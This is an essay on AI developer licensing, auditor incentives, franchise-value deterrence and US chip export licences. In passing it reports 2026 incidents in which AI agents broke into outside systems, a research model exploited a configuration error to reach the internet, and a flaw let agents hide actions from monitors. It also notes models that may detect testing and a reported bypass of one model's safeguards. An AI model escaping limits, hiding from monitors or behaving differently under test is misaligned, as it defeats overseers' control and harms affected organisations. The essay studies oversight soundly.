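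California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025) describes an early version of SB 813 in which the state's attorney general would have chosen private bodies to certify AI models for renewable three-year terms. A later analysis by the California State Assembly defined a verification organisation as an auditor that a state agency had designated for its expertise. A registry open to every auditor that meets its standards creates little scarcity, but designation gives officials more discretion. The value of a designation will depend on how many developers need an assessment from a designated body, whether because a law requires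 it or because customers and insurers insist on it.

The weakness of these schemes is that developers choose and pay their own assessors. Assessors might then compete by being lenient, as officials do when applicants can choose between them. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, has also warned of capture and of "regulatory moats" that protect established companies.

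The FRONTIER Act relies heavily on the threat of revocation to keep assessors honest. The government would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The bill would protect licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over disasters involving those models. This should encourage more organisations to enter the business, but it would also leave an assessor with little to lose apart from its licence.

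Whether that is enough depends partly on how many clients an assessor has. Suppose it has *n* equally valuable clients, and one threatens to leave unless the assessor overlooks a weakness. If the assessor refuses, it keeps *n* − 1 clients. If it agrees, it keeps all *n* with probability 1 − *q*, where *q* is the chance that the government finds out and revokes its licence. Refusing is more profitable only if

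*n − 1 > n(1 − q)*, or *q > 1/n*

An assessor with five clients would refuse to give in if the probability of revocation were above 20 per cent. With two clients, the probability would have to be above 50 per cent. An assessor with only one client would never lose money by giving in.

Only a handful of developers are likely to be large enough to need a licensed assessor, so more competition would leave each assessor with fewer clients. If five assessors had one client each, fees would be low, but every assessor would depend completely on the company it was judging. A single assessor for all five could ignore threats to leave because its clients would have no alternative, but it could also charge them far more than its costs. The government would also find a sole assessor's licence the hardest to revoke. It could avoid this choice by assigning assessors to developers and setting their fees,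 which would prevent developers from dropping an assessor for being honest and stop assessors from overcharging when there are few of them.

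## Would AI developers behave better to keep a licence?

The leading AI developers already have a lot to lose, although none of them needs a licence in the United States. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). A government therefore doesn't have to keep competitors out to give such a company something to protect, but requiring a licence would give the government a way to take that value away.

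### What a licence would put at risk

Market value overstates what a developer would lose with its licence, because shareholders also own the company's cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the listing, and the share sale raised roughly $105 billion more. At the offer price the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Subtracting the cash leaves a little under $1.3 trillion, part of which reflects assets and staff that could earn money elsewhere. Market value can also change quickly, and Anthropic's shares fell by about a tenth within hours of the first trade.

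Suppose that revocation would cost a developer's owners $1 trillion and that the discount factor is 0.9. Under the deterrence condition derived earlier, a 1 per cent probability of revocation deters misconduct that would gain the developer up to $9 billion, while a probability of 0.01 per cent deters gains of only up to $90 million. A regulator could reach the higher probability by detecting half of all violations and revoking the licence in one out of fifty detected cases. It would reach the lower one if it detected one violation in a hundred and revoked the licence in one out of a hundred detected cases.

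If enforcement is weak enough, the threat of losing a trillion dollars has almost no deterrent effect. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi. At that rate, $9 billion is about seven weeks of revenue and $90 million is about half a day's.

Some of the value is at risk even without a licence. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers, and many of its largest clients had no long-term contract, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). If a shortcut already carries a 0.5 per cent chance of an accident that would drive customers away and destroy the company, that risk alone would deter the company from taking it for a gain of up to $4.5 billion. A further 1 per cent chance of revocation would raise that limit to about $13.5 billion.

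Customers mostly punish failures that affect them. Trout argues that competition pushes developers to fix common faults, such as made-up answers, because an unreliable model sells badly. Preparing for a rare catastrophe brings no such advantage over rivals, so a licence could add most to developers' incentives there.

### What the owners would keep

A developer's owners would keep some of its value after revocation. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion lost its American licence but could sell its chips and other equipment for $150 billion and keep foreign operations worth $250 billion. Its owners would lose $600 billion, and a 1 per cent probability of revocation would deter misconduct that gained them up to $5.4 billion, compared with $9 billion if they stood to lose the full $1 trillion. They would lose even less if they could sell the models to a licensed rival, much as Crown's shareholders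 sold their shares at a good price.

An AI developer's owners cannot sell its staff, and Trout points out that California, where many of the staff work, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. If a team left for a rival, the owners would lose its value, but the team members might lose little more than some unvested shares. An engineer who cuts corners may therefore fear losing the licence much less than the owners do.

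Anthropic's leaders are also large owners. Amodei, the chief executive, and his six co-founders hold about 10 per cent of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. A special share was to give them 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). If losing a licence reduced the company's value, together they would bear far more of the loss than a hired chief executive with a small shareholding.

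### Could a regulator detect misconduct?

An inspector can check whether a developer ran a required safety test, but it is harder to know whether the result is reliable. Anthropic's draft prospectus described a model's potential to detect that it was being tested as a "significant limitation" on the company's ability to assess safety, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The prospectus also warned that unexpected capabilities might emerge during training and go unnoticed until after release. In such cases even the developer may not know that its model is dangerous, and the most the threat of losing a licence can do is encourage it to look harder.

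A valuable licence might also make developers behave worse. Suppose a developer suspects that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, have broken into other companies' systems. If reporting this would add a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of losing a licence worth $1 trillion, the report would cost the developer $1 billion in expectation. The developer might prefer not to investigate. A regulator can counter this by punishing concealment much more severely than the incident itself.

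Technical thresholds leave room for evasion too. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that it is unclear how to measure the computing power used to train a model, such as whether to count work repeated after a failed training run or computing used to generate artificial training data. A developer could pick whichever answers kept its model just below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead decide which companies to regulate by something like their total yearly spending on AI research.

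The small number of developers should make supervision easier. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier, so a regulator could keep staff at each one, whereas bank supervisors watch thousands of banks. Developers also keep records that inspectors could use. OpenAI runs automated checks on its most capable models while they use tools, and aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding a concern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

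Those records are only as reliable as the monitoring behind them. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from its monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes.

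### Would a government close a developer it relies on?

The Pentagon struggled to give up a single AI developer in 2026. In March it ordered its staff and contractors to stop using Anthropic's models within six months, because the company had refused to drop safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Some military users were slow to comply, and others went back to sorting data by hand in Excel, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). One contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. A Pentagon memo allowed exemptions for critical work where "no viable alternative exists", as Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon* reports.

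Even so, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The government's dependence on those models seems to have slowed the move but not prevented it, at least while other developers could offer substitutes.

But the Pentagon was only one customer. Closing a developer would cut off every business and agency that uses its models, and would hurt its suppliers. Anthropic's November filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing, according to Observer. If the company lost its licence, partners such as Amazon and Google would have to find other customers for that capacity. A government might hesitate to cause so much harm to other firms, just as it hesitates to close a large bank.

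Withdrawing a single model is easier. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. It then added a filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of tests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), while Mythos 5 remained available only to vetted organisations.

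This is the closest the United States has come to suspending an AI licence, and the government took only days to act. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers had an alternative. The cost to the company was probably small relative to its total value. thezvi's figures imply revenue of about $127 million a day in the second quarter. If the order stopped a fifth of that for 18 days, Anthropic lost about $460 million in revenue.

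The order did less to show developers how to avoid another suspension. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. The company had an interest in making these complaints, but if developers cannot tell what will lead to a suspension, fear of one gives them little guidance on how to behave.

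More generally, the threat deters misconduct only to the extent that misconduct makes the loss more likely. Let *r* be the chance that a government revokes the licence of a developer that has behaved well, perhaps because of a political quarrel. A developer that behaves then has a future worth *d(1 − r)V*, and one that misbehaves has *g + d(1 − q)V*. The deterrence condition becomes

*g ≤ d(q − r)V*

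With $1 trillion at stake and a *q* of 1 per cent, an *r* of 0.6 per cent reduces the limit from $9 billion to $3.6 billion.

The Pentagon dispute is a reason to take *r* seriously, because it was about the limits Anthropic set on the use of its models, not an accident or a broken safety rule. A federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. But in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk by two votes to one, while accepting that the company's intentions might be noble, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). An opinion article in Common Dreams that calls for AI licences also warns against letting any administration use them to extract favours, such as unrestricted military access to models.

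### When haste makes the company more valuable

A developer that hopes to lead the industry may gain more from a shortcut as the industry grows. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and would lose 90 per cent of that value if its licence were revoked. If releasing a model a month early, before finishing its safety tests, would make the developer 2 per cent more valuable, it would gain $20 billion. A 1 per cent chance of revocation would not deter it, because the expected loss is only $9 billion. If the developer were worth $2 trillion, the expected loss would rise to $18 billion, but the gain would rise to $40 billion. At either size, the chance of revocation would have to be at least 2.2 per cent to deter the early release.

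The 2 per cent is an assumption, and the evidence on how much a developer gains by moving quickly is indirect. Anthropic's prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as necessary to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow the pace of model improvement. Later that month Anthropic released a new model, which The Korea Times described as a move to counter OpenAI's momentum. thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless its rivals do.

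On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe, whatever the business pressure. Anthropic could keep this promise and still release models quickly once it thinks they are safe. But Anthropic itself decides when they are safe, and in a competitive market it gains by deciding sooner.

A licence could help here if its conditions required all developers to pause together, because none would then need to fear falling behind. Developers would still be tempted to keep training secretly, since one that did so while its rivals waited could take the lead. A common pause would therefore depend heavily on detecting secret training.

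Long-term contracts for computing power add to the pressure to keep going. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, in IBTimes UK, cites a September 2026 Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade and would owe about 80 per cent of this whether or not it used the capacity. The $900.9 billion in the November filing covers a longer period, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

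Such payments limit what a company can save by withdrawing a model. Suppose a model brings in $10 billion a month and uses $6 billion of computing. If the developer could cancel the computing, withdrawing the model for a month would cost it $4 billion. If it still had to pay 80 per cent of the computing bill, it would save only $1.2 billion, and the withdrawal would cost it $8.8 billion.

The Common Dreams article argues that these commitments create a strong incentive against any pause, even one that a company's own safety researchers recommend. It calls for licences to include a power to halt training that no computing contract can override. But fixed costs also make a suspension more costly for a developer that breaks the rules. A nuclear reactor's high daily earnings similarly discourage its owner from pausing operation and make a suspension more costly.

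Anthropic is also better able to afford a pause than its total commitments suggest, because only $70.7 billion of them fall due in the year to September 2027, less than it raised from the listing. A developer with the same bills and less cash might not be able to afford a pause.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

Several highly valued companies had trouble controlling their AI agents in 2026. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during security tests.

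After a serious incident in July, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. It also shelved the planned release of a new model after internal safety tests, the Wall Street Journal reported.

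Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's stricter security standards caused significant costs and delays to its research, and that its expanded monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing being monitored.

OpenAI gave up time and money by pausing without any licence at stake, which could mean that franchise value already works. But the company was worth hundreds of billions of dollars before the incidents, and that value did not prevent them. The September incident came only weeks after the August pause.

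The record doesn't show whether developers would behave better to keep a licence, because none had one to lose. OpenAI may have paused to avoid lawsuits, to keep its customers and staff, or to prevent stricter laws. Its managers may also have thought that continuing was too dangerous. A configuration error is different from a decision to take a risk for profit, although a company with more to lose might have spent more on preventing such errors. The public hears mainly about incidents that companies find and disclose, so a developer with a clean record may be careful or may be failing to look for incidents.

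A proper test would compare developers that could lose a licence with similar ones that could not. A law with a size threshold might eventually allow this, much as nineteenth-century capital rules let Carlson and colleagues compare banks in towns above and below a population cutoff. But they could study every national bank in the country, and five to ten AI companies are too few for a reliable comparison.

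The pauses show that a developer can stop frontier training for a week or two and then resume. A regulator could therefore order a short pause without endangering the company's survival, and developers have more reason to believe a threat of a pause than a threat of closure.

### Harm too large for any company to pay for

Anthropic could for now pay a $20 billion liability, which Trout doubted in 2025, because its listing raised more than $100 billion, including the private placement. But a catastrophe could cost far more. An accident that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm, counting each life at $10 million. That is about five times what Anthropic was worth on its first day of trading, and every developer is probably judgment-proof against a loss that large.

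A licence would not provide money for victims, because its value disappears when the company loses it. It would give the owners more to lose, but a $1 trillion stake is still only a tenth of the harm. In the earlier example with that ratio, an accident remained about three times as likely as it should have been. After an accident that killed everyone, no regulator would be left to revoke the licence. For the worst risks, the regulator therefore has to threaten to revoke the licence for shortcuts it can find before an accident.

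Money may also matter less to the people who run these companies than the deterrence condition assumes. Trout asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. He suspects not, because the industry's leaders seem to believe that whoever wins the race will decide humanity's future. This is only an intuition, but it may count in favour of licensing, because a founder who isn't deterred by a huge fine might still fear an order to stop building AI.

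### How far the comparison with banks goes

AI developers most resemble banks in that other people would bear much of their potential losses. A developer's owners keep the profits from an early release, while the public bears most of the harm from a catastrophe. Trout adds that a government might rescue the AI industry after a disaster if it considered the industry critical to the economy or national security, and developers that expect a rescue have less reason to be careful.

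In both banking and AI, one firm's failure can also hurt the others. A bank's collapse can frighten depositors elsewhere, and an AI disaster could turn the public against every developer. Nuclear operators faced the same problem after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Trout considers the institute unusually effective, partly because the government could still revoke the licence of an operator that ignored its peers. He thinks the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, is very far from being able to play that role.

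The comparison with banks is much weaker when it comes to losing the licence. A bank can lose its charter by becoming insolvent, even if no one proves misconduct, whereas a developer that skips a safety test may stay solvent and grow for years. Its rivals may also lack the computing capacity to take over its customers.

A bank in the model by Hellmann and colleagues gambles its future profits for a quick one, whereas an AI developer that rushes a release is trying to increase its future profits. If those profits are worth more, the developer has more to lose from having its licence revoked, but also more to gain from releasing first.

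## Lobbying over AI rules and chip export licences

No American law requires a licence to develop AI, but developers are already trying to shape AI rules. Chipmakers do need licences to sell some of their most powerful AI chips to China. Those licences can be worth billions of dollars, and officials have wide discretion over who gets them.

### The fear that licences would protect incumbents

When Altman asked the Senate to license AI development in 2023, some critics concluded that OpenAI wanted to keep competitors out. Writing for Econlib, an economics website, Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro argued that high training costs already made entry difficult and that regulatory capture would make it "virtually impossible", allowing OpenAI to stay profitable without constantly improving its products. Their evidence was that OpenAI stood to gain and that Altman had met legislators in private,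 but both would also be true if he sincerely feared the technology.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that AI regulation can favour large developers even if everyone involved is sincere. It relies on Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", named after two groups that support a ban on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because they can sell more illegal liquor. In its account, safety advocates make AI regulation respectable, and large developers help to write the details because officials need their expertise. The developers can then define the legal categories so that most of the cost falls on their rivals, while entrepreneurs who have not yet started a company have nobody to lobby for them.

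According to R Street, fierce competition gives developers a strong reason to seek this protection. The lead in AI had passed back and forth among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices had fallen by roughly 80 per cent since 2023.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, objects to licensing AI because of the agency's experience with more than three million radio licences. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he recalls that broadcasting licences originally came with expectations of fairness and a diversity of voices, which the industry gradually persuaded the government to weaken or drop. The licences also made their holders rich, and the holders used the resulting political power to protect themselves. If the safety conditions on AI licences were dropped in the same way, the licences would still protect developers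 from competitors.

However, Wheeler also gives a reason to think this outcome is less likely. He points out that anyone can download and modify open AI models, and compares unlicensed developers to pirate radio stations. If those models remain good substitutes for licensed ones, a licence cannot create much scarcity rent. Incumbents would gain a lot only if the government also suppressed the substitutes. Wheeler does propose a new federal agency to enforce standards for all AI providers.

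### When incumbents prefer weak rules

An established developer has to pay for regulation too. Suppose a new rule would cost it $100 million a year, and a rival's entry would reduce its profits by $500 million a year. The developer gains from the rule only if it reduces the chance of entry by more than 20 percentage points. An annual cost of $100 million is unlikely to deter a rival that much if the rival can raise billions for training. The rule deters entry even less if small companies are exempt, as they are from the heaviest duties in the FRONTIER Act.

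If the government does nothing, the developer saves the $100 million, and the public bears any harm the developer cannot pay for. The largest developers may gain most, because they run the most powerful models. The absence of regulation can therefore be a privilege worth lobbying for, even though it does not keep competitors out.

People who work on AI policy seem to worry more about weak rules than about entry barriers. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February of that year with a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. A few of the interviewees were in Europe. The team did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They defined capture as policy that harms the public interest because of industry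 influence, which includes rules that are too weak.

Most interviewees feared that companies would obtain weak regulation or none, but did not think this had already happened in the United States. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it mattered much. One said that talk of regulatory barriers made no sense when a training run cost a billion dollars. The other said developers were not trying to protect a market position because they had not yet turned their models into successful businesses. That second reason no longer holds, given how much revenue Anthropic now earns.

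### Influence over what officials know

Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews identified agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned "information management", such as withholding facts about a model or publicising only its successes. These counts measure how often experts recognised each channel, not how much it changed policy, and the interviewer had shown the experts a list of channels to choose from.

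Companies can set the agenda by telling officials that regulation would let China win an arms race, or by publishing voluntary safety policies that later become the model for legislation. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details because they know far more about them than their opponents do, and that arguing on those terms "feels like you're just losing". Industry expertise can also improve a rule, so Wei and colleagues do not treat all such influence as harmful.

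A developer that influences what its regulator learns could undermine a licence without keeping any rival out. Suppose the regulator would revoke the licence if a safety test revealed a dangerous model. If the developer persuades the regulator to replace a test that detects half of all dangerous models with one that detects a tenth, the chance of losing the licence over a dangerous model falls by four-fifths. The licence is still worth as much and the law still looks strict, so a critic who looked only for barriers to entry would miss the change.

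The amount of lobbying shows who has the most access, though it does not by itself show what companies want. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of American lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them. In the European Union, 77 per cent of senior Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry.

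Some companies have lobbied for weaker rules. One European interviewee said companies had tried to raise the threshold of computing power at which the EU's AI Act treats a model as advanced. Two others said Cédric O, a former French official, had lobbied for an exemption that would help Mistral, an AI company he had co-founded. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said it would donate to candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy". Another interviewee said many elected officials understood this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

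Public attention can counteract this influence, because politicians have more to lose by siding with an industry when voters are watching. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll from the November 2026 elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

### Support for a bill and the motive behind it

A company may support regulation because it sincerely believes the rules are needed, because it hopes to benefit from them, or for both reasons. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that some companies care about public safety. They also said a large company might want the law to require what it already does, since that would cost it little and force its competitors to catch up.

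Anthropic's draft bill shows how hard it can be to tell whether a proposal is rent-seeking. According to CNA's summary of an October 2026 Politico report, the bill would let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. It would also forbid federal agencies and officials outside the Commerce Department from suspending a model.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that restriction after the government's order in June and its dispute with the Pentagon. The restriction could also serve the public, because a developer that might lose its permission for political reasons has less to gain by behaving well. But it could stop another agency from acting quickly on a danger that agency noticed first. None of this would do much to keep out small companies, which the framework behind the draft exempts.

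Support for a licensing bill is weak evidence of a developer's motives. Suppose half of all developers sincerely want safety and half want protection from competitors. If 80 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second would support the bill, a supporter has a 43 per cent chance of belonging to the second group, slightly below the initial 50 per cent. A request for a clause that shields existing developers and does nothing for safety is much stronger evidence. If 10 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second would ask for such a clause, a developer that asks for one has an 86 per cent chance of belonging to the second group.

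Wei and colleagues note that many companies that favour regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Companies' private requests are therefore more revealing than their public support for regulation.

### Paying for permission to export chips

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides whether companies may export advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, responded to earlier controls by designing weaker chips for Chinese customers, including the H20. In 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too, then agreed in August to let Nvidia sell it in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Nvidia's rival AMD received similar terms.

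The status of this payment was unclear. Nvidia said in a filing quoted by Capital Brief that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15 per cent but had published no regulation requiring it. The company had not yet earned anything under the licences. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) pointed out two possible legal obstacles: the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a federal statute forbids the bureau to charge fees for export licences.

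In December 2025 President Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the government. Under a rule published in January 2026, officials would review such sales case by case instead of refusing them by default. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), an applicant had to show that the sale would not reduce the supply available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips. Officials could check the test result fairly easily, but judging the effect on supply would require more discretion.

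Taking a share of revenue is similar to auctioning a licence, because the government collects part of the licence's value. But the highest bidder for a radio frequency is often the company that can make best use of it, whereas a Chinese company's willingness to pay for chips does not show whether it will pass them to the military. The payment also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales. In a letter published by Rep. Amo's office, Democratic lawmakers called this a "perverse incentive" and said the 25 per cent charge was probably illegal.

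### What the released records show

In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish confidential licensing information. From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and the Bureau of Industry and Security approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

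| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies when approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | Yes |
| Alibaba | about 950,000 | 75,000 | No |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | No |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | No |
| All Chinese buyers | 3.4 million | over 879,000 | |

The committee emphasised that the government had approved sales to companies that the Pentagon associates with China's military. The four companies in the table account for 31 per cent of the approved chips. Only Tencent was on the Pentagon's list when the bureau approved the sales, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants despite Pentagon*. The Pentagon had added the other three in February and quickly withdrawn them, then listed them again in June, before Mast released the records. Officials may still have known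 enough to refuse sales to those three, but they did not ignore a current listing.

The records do not suggest that officials approved every sale to raise money. If each chip sold for $20,000 and the government took a quarter, the approved sales would have brought in about $4.4 billion. Approving the rest would have added $12.6 billion, but officials had not done so by May. They may have had security concerns or a backlog.

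Approval also did not guarantee a sale, because China's government had to allow the purchases too. None of the chips had arrived by May, and a Commerce official said in July that very few had shipped, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia then earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. It has since stopped those shipments. These licences were therefore worth little relative to the rest of Nvidia's business, although the chips companies had asked to sell would have been worth far more.

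### Nvidia's influence and the inquiries in Congress

Lau and colleagues report that Trump's decision on H200 chip sales to China followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who had built a close relationship with the president. After Huang resigned, Trump and his vice-president pressed Nvidia's board in November 2026 to reinstate him. He returned 11 days after resigning.

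The administration may have had reasons other than Huang's access for granting the licences. Media reports attributed the decision partly to claims that the Chinese company Huawei had improved its chips, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. If China could make good substitutes, American restrictions would achieve less. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, replied that Huawei's gains came from a chip obtained illegally from foreign suppliers, and that its next product would probably be worse.

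Congress has been less willing than the president to allow such sales. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill requiring licences for certain chip exports, despite opposition from within the White House (Roll Call, 2026). By late November House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to that year's defence bill.

The most serious allegations concern enforcement. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, allegedly helped supply restricted chips to China. According to a New York Times report described by Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents had been investigating it for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then moved to the Justice Department, which says it followed proper procedure. The timing raises the question of whether Nvidia influenced the investigation, but the transfer to criminal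 prosecutors could also mean that officials took the case more seriously. In November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed to its list of companies subject to special export restrictions.

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. This defence depends on what Nvidia believed, and the Congressional Research Service notes that exporters' liability for how buyers use their products depends partly on what the exporters know. Such a rule can reward a company for not checking its buyers closely, much as a valuable licence can discourage an AI developer from investigating its own incidents. That does not prove that Nvidia avoided finding out whether its customers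 diverted chips.

House committees had questioned Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, in private earlier that week. According to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), lawmakers said afterwards that Teter had contradicted Huang, and Mast said that Nvidia had probably run its controls like a maker of video-game chips. These are politicians' descriptions of the interviews rather than findings.

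Nvidia says it has created the post of chief compliance officer, set up a board committee on export controls and developed technology to help detect smuggling. The inquiries are likely to continue well into 2027. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists their plans to investigate Nvidia, the Commerce Department and the White House's contacts with Nvidia's board.

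### How far developer licences would be similar

If officials had as much discretion over AI developers' licences, developers would probably lobby the president as well as the regulator. They would have more at stake than Nvidia did, since a developer licence would cover most of their business instead of a few sales to one country. Secrecy could make the lobbying harder to detect. Democratic lawmakers demanded the H200 licensing records in December 2025 (Rep. Meeks's office, 2025), but the public did not see the details for another 11 months.

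But export licences limit what particular customers can buy, and governments also use them to bargain with one another. In July 2025 the United States lifted licence requirements for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. An official who approves a sale to secure a trade concession may be carrying out government policy, whereas a safety regulator who overlooked a failed test for the same reason would be failing to do their job. A developer licence with published safety conditions would give officials less to bargain with.

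The chip licences are also poor evidence on whether a developer licence would keep out competitors, because Nvidia was trying to gain access to a market rather than exclude rivals from one. Nvidia and AMD both received approvals, and neither needed a licence to sell its chips at home.

The revenue-sharing arrangements are a clearer warning. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in yearly revenue had to pay the government 15 per cent of that for its licence. Revoking the licence would cost the Treasury $15 billion a year, unless customers moved to other developers that paid the same charge. The government would have a financial reason to keep an unsafe developer licensed, besides its reliance on the developer's models.

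## Keeping the penalty of licence loss without restricting entry

Licence holders can have something to lose even if the government does not cap the number of licences. The government can make each firm post a bond, which the firm forfeits for serious misconduct, or rely on the value that a firm has built up for itself and could not use without a licence.

### Four ways to give a firm something to lose

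Take a firm that could gain $200 million from misconduct, with a revocation probability of 10 per cent and a discount factor of 0.9. The deterrence condition, *g ≤ dqV*, requires a licence worth at least

*V = $200 million / (0.9 × 0.1) ≈ $2.22 billion*

If all of that value comes from scarcity, the licence has to earn its holder about $222 million a year above a normal return. Customers pay for this through higher prices whether the government gives the licence away or auctions it, because an auction only changes who receives the money.

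A bond can deter the same misconduct without making licences scarce. If the regulator holds $2 billion of the firm's money and can keep it as soon as misconduct is proved, a 10 per cent chance of losing the bond offsets the $200 million gain. The firm gets the money back if it leaves the business with a clean record, so its only cost is having the money tied up, which at 2 per cent a year comes to $40 million annually.

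A firm that already has $2.22 billion to lose needs neither a bond nor protection from competitors.

| Design | What the firm stands to lose | Yearly cost per firm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped licence, given away | Future scarcity profits | Customers pay $222 million, which the holder keeps | Shuts out qualified firms and invites lobbying |
| Capped licence, auctioned | Future scarcity profits | Customers pay $222 million; the government collects up to $2.22 billion at the start | Shuts out qualified firms; a holder in debt may gamble |
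| Uncapped licence with a bond | The $2 billion bond | The firm pays $40 million and probably passes it on to customers | Shuts out firms that cannot raise the bond |
| Uncapped licence, relying on existing value | Profits from skill, reputation and customer relationships | No extra cost | Does little to deter new or failing firms |

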